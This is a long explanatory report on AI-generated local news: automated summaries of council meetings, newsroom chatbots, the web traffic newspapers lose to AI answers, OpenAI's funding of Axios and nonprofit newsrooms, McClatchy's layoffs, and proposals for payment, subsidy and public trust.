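The town first has to record the meeting and put the recording online. Speech-recognition software then transcribes it. Civic Sunlight collects transcripts from municipal websites and uses eight language models and its own code to pick out and summarise the main topics. Its newsletter links each summary to the relevant moment in the video. No person writes any of it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Rise of AI Local News* (2025).

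A meeting summary can be available much sooner than the minutes. A small service called the-compact, which summarises meetings in Bloomfield Township, Michigan, adds each summary within a day of the video appearing. With a similar service, the resident in the invented Illinois town could have read about the 9% water-rate increase that week.

Some errors start in the transcript. Red Tape Recordings' *Regular Meeting* (2026), an unedited AI transcript of a council meeting in Mayfield, Utah, ends the Pledge of Allegiance "with liberty and justice for God". Readers who know the Pledge can spot that mistake, but they would have no reason to suspect a misheard tax rate. In the same site's *Kennebunkport Budget Board* (2026), from a town in Maine, what must have been a mass gathering ordinance became the "mask gathering ordinance". A summary generated from that transcript could easily describe a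 rule on masks. The site warns that its transcripts may also contain plausible sentences that nobody said.

Civic Sunlight's best-known transcription error, a misspelling of Megunticook Lake, was harmless and amused its subscribers. Its worst known error came from summarizing. In November 2024, its newsletter for Concord, New Hampshire, reported that the city council had approved funding for Memorial Field and the Penacook Library Activity Center. The council had only discussed the field, and the money for the library dated from years before. The software had a transcript of the whole discussion, but Catherine McLaughlin, who covered the meeting for the Concord Monitor, thought it lacked the background to make sense of it.

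Cochran told Columbia Journalism Review that the model is typically 90% to 95% accurate, without explaining what the percentage measures. If it is the share of statements that are correct, and errors occur at random, a newsletter with ten statements would contain at least one mistake 40% to 65% of the time.

Civic Sunlight's founders decided they needed people to check its output, and partnered with the Midcoast Villager, a Maine newspaper that had grown out of four older ones. The Villager's reporters can read all of Civic Sunlight's summaries, including those for places without a public newsletter, such as the small island of North Haven. The paper has never had enough staff to cover all these towns, but a reporter can now read a summary, decide whether it contains a story and look further. This helps protect the Villager's readers from errors in the summaries, but someone in Concord who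 gets the newsletter directly is protected only if a person checks that too.

Each meeting costs about $25 to summarise, so summarising four public meetings a month in one town would cost $1,200 a year, presumably excluding any time spent checking the results. In December 2024, the Concord Monitor counted 24 towns and cities covered by the service in Maine, two in New Hampshire and a handful in five other states. The following May, Columbia Journalism Review reported a total of about 20, so the service had either shrunk or changed how it counted. Just over a thousand people had signed up, an average of about 50 per town. That is a small readership, but it may be larger than the number who would have watched the video.

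### What Nanopress takes from other newsrooms

A few council meetings a month can't fill a daily newsletter. Nanopress sends morning newsletters to more than 70 communities and neighbourhoods in the Boston area, and fills them by automatically copying information from local government, civic groups and news organisations. The media writer Dan Kennedy, who described it in September 2026, thought it the most well-intentioned of several recent AI projects. Nanopress seems to have grown out of Nano Media, a nonprofit that two Boston-area men had started by 2023. Barrett Media's *Can AI Really Revitalize Local Newsrooms?* (2023) describes how Nano Media used AI to turn recorded council and school committee meetings into news items.

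A summary of a public recording does not use a newspaper's reporting, though it may draw away some readers. When Nanopress summarizes a newspaper's story, it uses facts that somebody paid a reporter to find, without paying for the reporting itself. The summary may also reduce visits to the newspaper's site, because a subscriber who has already read the main points has less reason to go there, see its advertisements or donate. A prominent link could instead introduce people to a local outlet they had never heard of. Which effect is larger would depend on how much of each newsletter comes from news stories and how many people click the links.

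Nanopress is one of four AI networks covering Lexington, Massachusetts, which already has a working newsroom, the Lexington Observer. Kennedy reported in November that the Observer's Maggie Scales had counted the four networks. Jesse Floyd, who edits the nearby Belmont Voice, told Scales, "To put it bluntly, I think it's garbage." Floyd's paper competes with such services, but readers also gain little from four of them if all draw on the same meeting videos and the same few Observer stories.

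The Jersey Bee, the New Jersey outlet with the food pantry database, also collects updates from dozens of school websites, Facebook pages and other local outlets. The Fix's *How The Jersey Bee uses AI to deliver local news more effectively* (2025) explains that the newsroom keeps only items that meet its editorial guidelines. ChatGPT then drafts a summary and a headline for each item, and software sends it to whichever of 13 newsletters it suits. The outlet still relies on other people's reporting, but it does some of its own and publishes the selection under its own name.

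Patch, whose local sites mostly failed Medill's test for original reporting, began offering AI newsletters in 2025 and starts a new one as soon as one person in a community signs up. By March 2026 it had nearly a million subscribers across 14,000 communities, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2026). That is about 70 subscribers per community, not far from Civic Sunlight's 50, and newsletters this small can keep running because automated production costs so little.

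### Four chatbots and 185 questions

The Local NewsBot Studio at the University of North Carolina tested whether newsrooms could offer their own alternative to ChatGPT. Its researchers built chatbots for four news organisations in the American South-East. Each chatbot answered only from material its newsroom had supplied. *Why we built an audience-focused research project to test AI chatbots*, from the Center for Innovation and Sustainability in Local Media, describes the results.

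| Newsroom | What its chatbot was for |
| --- | --- |
| Atlanta Civic Circle | Civic and political questions before the 2025 local elections |
| Chapelboro | Finding and summarising the past year's local stories, and questions about the outlet |
| Henrico Citizen, Virginia | Finding and combining stories about the county, and customer service |
| The News Reporter, North Carolina | Subscriptions, advertisements, obituaries and other reader services |

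Over 45 days, the four chatbots received a total of 185 queries, about one per chatbot per day. Some users asked how to subscribe or what the latest story was. The chatbots for news coverage got more follow-up questions than those for customer service, but with so few queries, a handful of talkative users could account for the difference.

About a third of the conversations ended with the chatbot answering that it didn't know. Chatbots whose material did not update automatically often could not answer the question about the latest story. The researchers had put much of that material into spreadsheets by hand, and it began to go out of date as soon as the newsroom published something new. Keeping it current was the hardest part for small staffs. Building each chatbot took less than a month and required no technical staff in the newsroom.

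The newsrooms differed on how useful their chatbots were. One had fewer repetitive customer service calls, and another valued providing civic information before an election. Others found the chatbots of little use, especially where they were inaccurate or fitted badly into the website. Chatbots built for a narrow task did better than those that invited any question. Some users assumed they were talking to a general AI system. A chatbot's errors put the newsroom's reputation at risk, even with readers who had not understood that the answers came from its reporting.

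### What a fixed set of documents changes

These chatbots differ from ChatGPT mainly in what they can search. A NewsBot chatbot can search only the documents someone has chosen for it, not the open web. Civic Sunlight narrows the source material further by giving its models a particular meeting to summarise.

A fixed collection keeps out a lot of bad material. The Henrico Citizen's chatbot could not have picked up a Prism article, a page about the next county or a hoax about hot dogs. A fixed collection also makes the right page easier to find, which would help with the most common kind of failure in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If the answer isn't in the collection, the chatbot should tell the user so.

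Limiting a model to certain documents doesn't stop it from misreading them. Civic Sunlight had the transcript of the Concord meeting and still reported an approval that never happened. The restriction may have contributed to the error, since other web pages could have shown that the library project was already finished. An assistant with web access can find pages that correct such errors, though it can also be misled by inaccurate ones.

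A fixed set of pages keeps out old pages from other sources, but without regular updates it can also become outdated, as the NewsBot chatbots' collections did within weeks. Someone has to maintain the collection, and a town that has lost its paper may have nobody to do it.

A chatbot of this kind cannot supply what its documents leave out. If councillors settle a vote over the phone beforehand, the transcript will record only the show of hands. If the engineer gives a wrong figure for the cost of a new pump and nobody in the room objects, even an accurate summary will repeat it. Likewise, a chatbot built on a newsroom's archive will have no information about a school closure that the newsroom did not cover.

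### Sending residents to the meetings

*Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI projects in local news should build on what residents see and want to know, instead of using AI mainly to produce traditional journalism more cheaply. Its model is Documenters, a programme that the Chicago nonprofit City Bureau runs in more than 20 cities. The programme pays residents to attend public meetings and take notes, which newsrooms can use.

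A service that relies on recordings can cover only meetings that take place and end up online. In New Jersey, the manager of Newark's programme arrived at a county meeting to find the doors locked and no sign showing where to go. The city's page of upcoming events was empty. Months of attendance and some public pressure helped to fill it, and a summary service could now use that calendar too.

Officials may also behave better when someone is watching. The essay cites research showing that members of Congress bring less money to their districts when local press coverage of them is weak. But it acknowledges that nobody knows whether councillors take more notice of a resident in the room than of a camera and a transcript. If the camera works as well, this argument for paying people to attend is much weaker.

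The essay also argues that residents' notes are better material for a chatbot. Its author gave one version of ChatGPT the notes from 100 meetings in Cleveland, Ohio, told it to use nothing else, and asked how to get more time to fix a building code violation. Ordinary ChatGPT, with web access, explained the formal process. The version with the notes added that the board had repeatedly refused people who didn't attend their hearings, and advised anyone who couldn't attend to ask for a new date.

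This is a good example of information that residents can collect and an official page may omit, but it covers only one question. The author built the chatbot and judged the answers, and the instructions for the notes version asked for help navigating the city's policies, which could explain some of the improvement. The notes version also suggested asking whether the city offered financial help for repairs. The essay credits it with pointing people towards a hardship waiver, although the answer did not establish that one existed. A fair test would put many questions to both versions, give them the same instructions and have someone who knows the board mark the answers.

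City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) introduces a newer use of AI at Documenters, a briefing for residents who are about to cover an unfamiliar public body. One resident in Chicago had complained about arriving in the middle of a long discussion without knowing what it was about. AI drafts the briefing from earlier notes, and human editors correct it. The briefing covers the body's background, recent topics, regular speakers and jargon. City Bureau has more than 15,000 sets of observations, too many for staff to search by hand before every meeting.

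The briefing gives a person the background that Civic Sunlight's software lacked in Concord. A resident who had read that the library was already open would be unlikely to report that the council had just approved the money for it. This approach costs more than an automated summary because someone still has to be paid to attend the meeting.

### Where the services operate

All of these projects need source material, so they might start in places with recorded meetings, good websites or working newsrooms, and reach news deserts last, if at all. The pattern so far mostly supports this objection.

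| Service | Where it operates | What has to exist first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civic Sunlight | About 20 towns in Maine and nearby states | Meeting records online |
| Nanopress | More than 70 communities around Boston | Updates from government, civic groups and news organisations |
| Local NewsBot Studio | Four newsrooms in the South-East | A newsroom with material to supply and time to update it |
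| Documenters | More than 20 cities | Money to pay residents, and an organisation to run the programme |

The NewsBot Studio could not have worked without newsrooms, and Nanopress operates in Massachusetts, which has no news desert counties. A commentator quoted in Nieman Lab's *Can Massachusetts hyperlocal startups reconnect communities to the news* (2024) said the state's news start-ups are mostly in wealthy places such as Brookline and Newton, not in old industrial cities such as Lawrence or in rural towns. Nanopress can send a newsletter to a town without a start-up, but it will have less to put in it.

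A town with a newspaper may still lack local news. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Haunted By Ghost Papers* (2024) reports that, in 500 papers owned by the five largest chains, an average of more than a third of the front page came from elsewhere. Summaries of council meetings could be valuable to readers of such papers. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights* describes a healthier paper, the Illinois Times in Springfield, which has one full-time reporter and uses a service called See Gov to help with council meetings the reporter can't attend.

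Commercial pressure also pulls these companies towards larger places. Cochran told Columbia Journalism Review that Civic Sunlight adds the most value in small towns and news deserts, but that starting there is "the hardest way to grow a company". The company was planning trials in bigger cities in Ohio, Massachusetts and Texas. *AI 'newsroom' coming to your town in Colorado?* (Hutchins, 2026) reported in December that Daily News, a company that helps people start AI-written papers based on public meetings, had been looking for editors in Aurora and Ouray, Colorado. Both places already have a newspaper. Tim Regan-Porter, who runs the Colorado Press Association, thought that a clearly labelled digest of meetings could be useful where there is very little coverage. But if people came to think the digest met their town's need for news, raising money for a reporter could become harder.

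Some very small places have such services. Mayfield's council could be covered because Utah's public notice website carried the audio of its meeting. Civic Tech Field Guide lists Local Minutes, a chatbot with access to millions of pages of municipal documents from small towns in Vermont. Neither service requires a local newsroom, so access to a town's records may be a bigger obstacle than its lack of reporters. *Expanding Coverage* describes another summary service, tldrgov, which can't cover towns that still keep their records on paper. The service also had to turn down a request for Hyde Park, Vermont, because other software has no way to collect data from the town's website. In Illinois, a council without full-time web staff doesn't have to post even its minutes online, so a state website like Utah's could let these services cover many small councils at once.

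Even when software works from a recording or a set of minutes, someone still has to check what it writes. In December 2025, Citizen Portal, which supplies Daily News with its material, published an article about Winter Harbor, Maine. The article, *Content eligibility flag* (2025), appears to be a note the software wrote for its own use. It lists votes, financial figures and a pending legal matter as reasons the minutes were suitable for an article, but gives no details of any of them.

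## Who pays for the reporting that assistants use: OpenAI, Axios and McClatchy

Civic Sunlight can summarise a council meeting for about $25, but it takes a reporter to find out what nobody mentioned there. Newspapers have mostly paid reporters' salaries from advertising and subscriptions. When an assistant answers a question using a newspaper's story, the person who asked has less reason to visit the paper's website. If the paper then earns less and cuts its reporting staff, the assistant will have fewer local stories to use.

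The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this argument than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| AI answers lead to fewer visits to websites | Measured in a randomised experiment, but not for local news separately |
| Fewer visits reduce a newspaper's income | Reported by publishers, with the share due to AI unknown |
| Lower income leads to fewer reporters | Documented at some large publishers, inferred for small-town papers |
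| Fewer stories make later answers worse | Inferred from how assistants search |

Counties that are already news deserts have no newspaper income to lose, so the argument about lost income mainly concerns the 1,525 counties that had a single news source in 2025, and the regional papers that still occasionally send someone to report from a neighbouring county.

### How many visits AI answers take away

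The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers. Participants installed a browser extension, which removed Google's AI summaries for one randomly chosen group and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. A second group saw Google's normal page. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behaviour because of the test.

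Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the summaries cut visits by 38%. ProMarket gives a figure of 39.8%, from a later version of the results. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved much the same. By a rough calculation, the loss across all searches was about 15%.

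*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The study could not rule out that people click less on some questions anyway because they only want a short answer. But in the experiment, searches with a hidden summary got almost as many clicks as searches that never triggered one, which suggests that the summary itself causes most of the difference.

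Research on Wikipedia gives a similar estimate. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to their German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced AI summaries. After the American launch in May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others. Americans account for only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic, so if the whole loss came from them, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because summaries also reached other countries that year. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

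Google argues that summaries help people find useful pages, so they search more and make better use of the sites they visit. Google News did help publishers in this way, and Spanish news sites lost visits when it was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mainly listed links, while a summary can answer the question by itself. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw summaries did not search more often. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that they also did not spend longer on the websites they reached, and that links inside the summaries produced only about 7% of the clicks on those searches.

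The experiment lasted two weeks, excluded phones and has not yet produced separate figures for news or local questions. A local paper's loss could be well below 15%, because Google doesn't show summaries for some news searches, or well above it if most of the paper's readers arrive with simple factual questions.

Chatbots send even fewer people to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many ChatGPT sessions don't involve looking for a web page, so the gap may be smaller for news questions. Still, sites that depend on advertising got a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. According to Press Gazette, AI services supplied an average of 0.4% of traffic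 to the 50 biggest American news sites in July 2026.

### Why AI doesn't explain the whole decline

Newspapers were losing online readers before Google launched its summaries. Medill's 2025 report found that traffic to 100 of the largest papers had fallen by more than 45% in four years, according to a summary on Claremont McKenna College's website. That figure doesn't show when the readers left, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that traffic to news sites had dropped after early 2023, over a year before the summaries arrived. Search visits fell after May 2024, but so did direct visits, which don't go through a search engine, and summaries on a search page can't easily explain that decline.

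Local papers' traffic losses also seem too large for summaries alone to explain. Medill's 2026 report put the drop in visits at 50%. Local News Industry Pulse cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic in two years. If summaries took 15% of these publishers' clicks from Google, most of the 60% loss had other causes. Even if summaries cut clicks by 38% on every search, a large part of the loss would remain unexplained.

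Some of the remainder may come from people who ask ChatGPT instead of searching. Households in Shi and colleagues' study made about 39% fewer ordinary searches 20 to 30 weeks after they started using it. But they chose when to start, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. After OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts in February 2025, the researchers found no overall change in those users' ordinary searches. Social media companies had also been sending publishers fewer readers, according to AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*.

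A newspaper's income doesn't fall at the same rate as its website visits. Dudley (2026) reports that the advertising company WPP Media forecast a 45.3% fall in American newspapers' print advertising in 2026, a loss of nearly $500 million, and 1.5% growth in their digital advertising. The forecast dates from December 2025, covers national papers too and may have been too optimistic about digital advertising. But a small weekly that depends on print advertising has more to fear from losing those advertisers than from ChatGPT.

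Some large publishers have cut jobs after losing search visits. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, leading it to cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The first two of those three years came before Google's summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan raise the possibility that job cuts then make AI answers worse, but they did not measure it. This is plausible because assistants already make many of their mistakes on local details that they can find little about.

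### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI funds some local reporting directly. In January 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would help Axios, a news company known for short email newsletters, open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama. The announcement did not include the amount of funding. A year later, Cohen wrote that Axios would add nine newsletters in 2026, bringing its total to 43 communities, and hire reporters in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio.

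OpenAI is paying to start 13 of Axios's 43 local newsrooms under a three-year deal, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). Axios staff also get free credits for OpenAI's business tools, and in return OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free stories.

Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, wants to find out whether AI can "automate everything you need in a local market other than the journalist". Prism did nearly the reverse and automated the articles. Axios's approach still means a very small newsroom. Early in 2026, the company advertised for one writer to produce two newsletters for the neighbouring Colorado counties of Douglas and Arapahoe. Robert Sanchez, a local journalist who had been through several rounds of layoffs, saw the job as a lifeline.

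OpenAI also supports the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. In 2023, OpenAI gave the project $5 million, plus another $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. In July 2026, it promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Under the first agreement, 31 of the project's more than 50 newsrooms received grants and built tools for tasks such as fundraising, translation, data analysis and answering readers' civic questions.

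An equal split of the new money among 50 newsrooms would give each $50,000 a year, which might pay for one junior reporter if none of it went on technology. The credits can't pay salaries. By comparison, Press Forward's *Changing How America Funds Local News* (2026) reports that its network of 144 funders has put nearly $600 million into local news since 2023.

Little of OpenAI's support seems to reach news deserts. The first four Axios cities already had local news organisations. An OpenAI programme with the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, supports big-city papers such as the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times, but most deserts are rural. Press Forward says Central Appalachia has the most deserts per capita of any region, and its chapter there offers outlets grants, investment and coaching.

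Axios has a sensible business reason to choose larger places. It wants to know whether a small newsroom that uses AI can support itself, which is unlikely in a county of 5,000 people because there are too few readers and advertisers. But success in Boulder would not show that the same model could work in Alexander County, Illinois.

Serving the deserts need not be expensive at first. Southern Illinois Source began with $100,000 to cover some of the meetings in five counties. At that rate, covering all 238 deserts would cost about $4.8 million, slightly less than OpenAI's new grant to the American Journalism Project. The coverage would be only occasional and would need continued funding, but it would put reporters in some council chambers that now have none.

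### McClatchy cuts reporters and expands AI

Most newspapers have no such sponsor. McClatchy, which owns 29 daily papers in 14 states, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes what several of the company's papers lost.

| Newspaper | Cuts |
| --- | --- |
| Idaho Statesman | 10 of 18 reporters and 3 of 4 editors |
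| The News Tribune, Tacoma | The reporter covering city hall and local schools |
| Tri-City Herald, Washington | The only Spanish-speaking reporter |
| Miami Herald | The city hall reporter, among others |
| El Nuevo Herald, Miami | All the writers |

None of these places becomes a news desert, because the papers still publish. But an assistant asked about Tacoma's city council may now have only the city's own account to use, as it would in a county without a newspaper.

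Earlier in the year, McClatchy had introduced a "Content Scaling Agent", an AI tool that mostly produces shorter versions of its reporters' articles. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee learned of it when an editor asked one of them to check an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Unionised staff across the chain refused to have their names on the AI versions. Many papers therefore used editors' names and disclosed the use of AI.

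McClatchy has given several explanations for the layoffs. Its vice president of local news, Greg Farmer, told staff in September that the company would invest in reporting that was "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate". City hall coverage seems to fit that description. When the union in Idaho asked about the layoffs, the company replied that they were not due to an inability to pay wages. An unnamed person close to the decision told the New York Times that the reason was business performance, not AI.

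McClatchy executives gave a much bleaker account at a staff meeting on 6 November, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026). They said the company's traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business. Its papers had lost 39% of their online visitors and 17% of their paying digital subscribers in a year. Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, said a reorganisation around AI would "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

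These accounts are compatible if McClatchy could afford its reporters in September but did not expect to for much longer. An employer in a labour dispute also has reason to avoid saying it is short of money, because the union can then ask to see its financial records. The fall in visitors fits the argument that AI answers are reducing newspapers' income, but the executives' figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. McClatchy also has heavy debts, and it had been cutting costs since a hedge fund bought it in 2020.

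The new strategy has little to do with councils or schools. McClatchy has started four websites, about crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sport, which carry AI-written articles and sponsored content. Kristine Sherred, a reporter at the News Tribune who leads the union in Washington state, came away from the meeting thinking that "it wasn't about news". The company has a good reason to seek a national audience for camping advice, which may well be more profitable than readers of Tacoma's council news, but this doesn't help Tacoma.

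### Whether the relationship is complementary

Cohen, OpenAI's head of economic policy, describes AI and journalism as complementary. In this view, good reporting makes ChatGPT more useful, and ChatGPT gives publishers new readers and cheaper ways of working. Cohen acknowledges that ChatGPT can help people find local news only if journalists still report it, and cites the million weekly prompts as evidence of demand.

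OpenAI needs somebody to report the news, but that doesn't ensure that it will pay them. Most publishers have no agreement with it, and few ChatGPT sessions send anyone to a website. Tom Rubin, who handles intellectual property at OpenAI, told Axios that the local news deals serve the company's mission and are not "commercial imperatives". When money is short, a company can more easily withdraw support it gives for the good of society than payments for reporting its business depends on.

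Critics quoted by Columbia Journalism Review object that the Axios deal lets a company worth $852 billion pick winners and losers in local journalism while improving its own reputation. In Kansas City, for example, OpenAI helped Axios enter a market where McClatchy's Kansas City Star was already struggling, and the Star was among the papers that lost staff in September. There is no evidence that Axios caused those cuts, and residents may be glad of another newsletter. But if its reporters depend on OpenAI's money, the newsletter could close if OpenAI ends the funding.

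The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, since Axios reports on OpenAI. Axios disclosed the deal in its article about the American Journalism Project grant and said it has editorial independence. VandeHei's answer to critics is that a publisher should accept payment if the price seems fair. That is reasonable for Axios, which had something to sell and could negotiate, but a weekly with one reporter has little bargaining power, and its refusal would hardly affect OpenAI.

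### Proposals for payment and subsidy

Publishers could ask for the right to keep their stories out of AI answers. In September 2025, the US judge in the Google search monopoly case declined to make Google offer this, noting that no publisher had testified about it. Radsch, who directs a research centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks the new experiment supplies the missing evidence, but doubts that letting publishers opt out one by one would help much. Google could still write a summary from other sites and show it above the link to a paper that had opted out.

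Opting out of Google's AI features can also reduce a site's traffic. One website that did so estimated that the features had been supplying 21% of its clicks, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. Some of those visitors may have returned through its ordinary listings. Opting out might be more effective for the only paper in a county, because Google would have no other report to summarise. Residents would then get an answer based on official pages, or on whatever else mentions the town.

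Waldman (2025), president of Rebuild Local News, argues in the Tech Policy Press article *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem* that AI companies should pay generously for the local stories they use. Microsoft has considered a similar system that would pay publishers according to use. This would reward papers whose work answers many questions, but assistants would have to track which newsroom supplied each fact, and they often fail even to name the newsroom.

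A newspaper in a very small county would earn little from being paid per use. At the rate implied by OpenAI's figure, a county of 5,000 people would send ChatGPT about 15 local-news prompts a week. If every answer used the local paper and earned it a dollar, which is probably far too generous, the paper would get $780 a year. The public value of reporting on a council doesn't depend on how many people ask about it. The reporting on officials' pay in Bell would have been worth the expense even if nobody had asked a chatbot about it.

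For this reason, Waldman also wants AI companies to invest in local news whether or not they use it. OpenAI planned to give its nonprofit arm a stake of about $100 billion in the business. Waldman calculates that a tenth of that could fund a $10 billion endowment paying out $450 million a year. Split equally, this would give each American county about $145,000, enough for a reporter or two. The annual total is still well short of the "few billion dollars a year" that Waldman thinks local news needs, and an endowment from one AI company would make newsrooms dependent on the value of its shares.

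Public subsidy avoids that dependence, but it raises the worry that politicians will favour friendly papers. Rebuild Local News prefers a fixed amount for every local journalist a newsroom employs, because officials then have less say over who gets the money. Illinois passed such a law in May 2024, with $25 million in tax credits over five years, according to Capitol Fax (2025). The state's commerce department, Illinois DCEO, offers $15,000 for each qualifying journalist and another $10,000 if the job is new. The credits are refundable, so a newsroom that owes little tax can still receive the money.

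In 2025 Illinois's tax credit programme for local news awarded more than $4 million and supported over 260 jobs at 55 news companies and organisations, according to Wirepoints' *Last year, Illinois started giving local news outlets tax credits*. Those figures come from *Supporting Local Reporting in Illinois*, published by Rebuild Local News, which helped design the law. In 2026 the state awarded $4.3 million, 40% of it to nonprofits, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *A Cross Section of Illinois News Entities Get $4.3 Million from State* (2026). By comparison, OpenAI's new cash grant to the American Journalism Project averages $2.5 million a year for the whole country.

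Some of the supported jobs might have survived without the credit. The strongest case that it made a difference is the Ford County Chronicle, the only news outlet in its county. Its co-publisher, Will Brumleve, told NPR Illinois (2025) that the paper would have closed without the credit. If so, the law kept one county off Medill's list for a small fraction of the cost of starting a newspaper. Brumleve has reason to praise a subsidy that benefits him, but the risk of closure was real, since the Chronicle's predecessor had closed only a few years earlier.

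The credit has not stopped closures in Illinois, which lost more papers than any other state in Medill's latest count, though nobody can tell how many it would have lost without the law. Other states are following. Six of them directed more than $80 million to local news in 2026, according to *Local News is Disappearing. Here’s How State Lawmakers Can Help in 2027* (Pearce, 2026). California's legislature passed a larger scheme for hiring and keeping journalists and sent it to the governor, according to *California Legislature Passes Nation’s Largest Proposed Investment in Community News* (Rebuild Local News, 2026).

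The Illinois credit has worked better at keeping reporters than at adding them. Newsrooms left 78% of the money for new jobs unclaimed in the first year, which suggests that only about 22 jobs qualified. A publisher who hires someone for $45,000 gets at most $25,000 back and has to pay the rest. The southern counties that have lost their papers usually have no publisher left to apply.

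## Whether trust in news passes to assistants

When a town's last newspaper closes, people who believed what it printed still want to know what the council decided. They may come to believe an assistant instead, or use one without believing it. Surveys and experiments on this question often use "trust" to mean three different things.

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source when surveyed. People rely on a source when they act on its answers, whether or not they say they trust it. A source is trustworthy if its answers are usually right and it makes clear when they might be wrong.

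People may say they trust a news source without relying on it. A retired teacher may call the county weekly the most honest paper around but not have opened it for years. In the Media Insight Project's survey, 67% of Americans aged 13 and over had at least some confidence in local news, but 47% never read a local newspaper or magazine, in print or online. (Some of them watch local television, which also counts as local news.) People may also rely on a source they say they don't trust. The teacher's neighbour may tell a pollster that chatbots make things up, then ask one when applications for school places close and post the form by that date. A source may also deserve trust without receiving it. The town clerk's minutes may be entirely correct, but a resident who suspects the council of hiding something neither believes nor reads them.

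Prism's page in Gallup had the opposite problem. It had thousands of followers, and some of them passed on its story about a robbery from six years earlier as news. People also have reason to be cautious about assistants. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that, in a 2025 test of four assistants, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers about the news.

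### Three ways residents could come to depend on an assistant

Trust transfer happens when people trust something new because it is linked to something they already trust. A citation is the most obvious link. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, interviewed 20 people about getting news from AI and found that they scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without opening the pages. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026), some called this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an answer that cited it.

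A local paper's name can have this effect only if the assistant mentions it, and in the Canadian audit ChatGPT almost never named the newsroom whose reporting it was asked about. In a news desert there may be no local paper to name. Marianne Aubin Le Quéré, another researcher quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, found that Google's summaries were shorter and less specific when the question concerned a news desert, such as one about crime statistics in a particular county. The summaries relied heavily on large databases and aggregators.

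Trust could also spread from one task to another. Someone who has used ChatGPT for help with a tax form and a letter to the landlord may well ask it about the school board and expect an equally good answer. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 24% of people who used chatbots for news said one reason was that a chatbot was the first place they went for most things. But a good letter is poor evidence that ChatGPT will be right about the school board, because a correct answer depends on somebody having reported what the board did.

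Finally, residents may rely on an assistant without trusting it, because nothing else is left. This reliance isn't a transfer of trust, and a survey about trust would not detect it. Hagar's interviewees knew that the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it. They used chatbots to get a general sense of the news and turned to established outlets for stories that mattered more. A resident of Alexander County has no such outlet for a story about the county board.

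### What links do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes an experiment conducted in spring 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI summaries to nine questions, including whether more civilian oversight of the police leads to more or less crime. They rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but one randomly chosen group also saw links to the sources, and another was told that the text was an ordinary search result.

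Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points, the same as if one person in eleven had given a rating one point higher. People were also slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. The main analysis treats all 44,343 ratings as independent, though each person gave nine, so it overstates how certain the results are. In a stricter check, the researchers reshuffled people among the groups at random, and a gap this large appeared only 3% of the time. The effect of links is therefore probably real, but small. The paper's other main result, that people trust AI answers less than identical search results, is based on a gap of 0.04 points and failed the same check.

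For seven of the questions, Li and Aral made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Ratings were 0.02 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The claim that links raise trust even when they are wrong is based on this result. The result supports the claim fairly well for broken links. But only two questions had an irrelevant link, so that estimate is very imprecise, and the data don't rule out a loss as large as the original gain.

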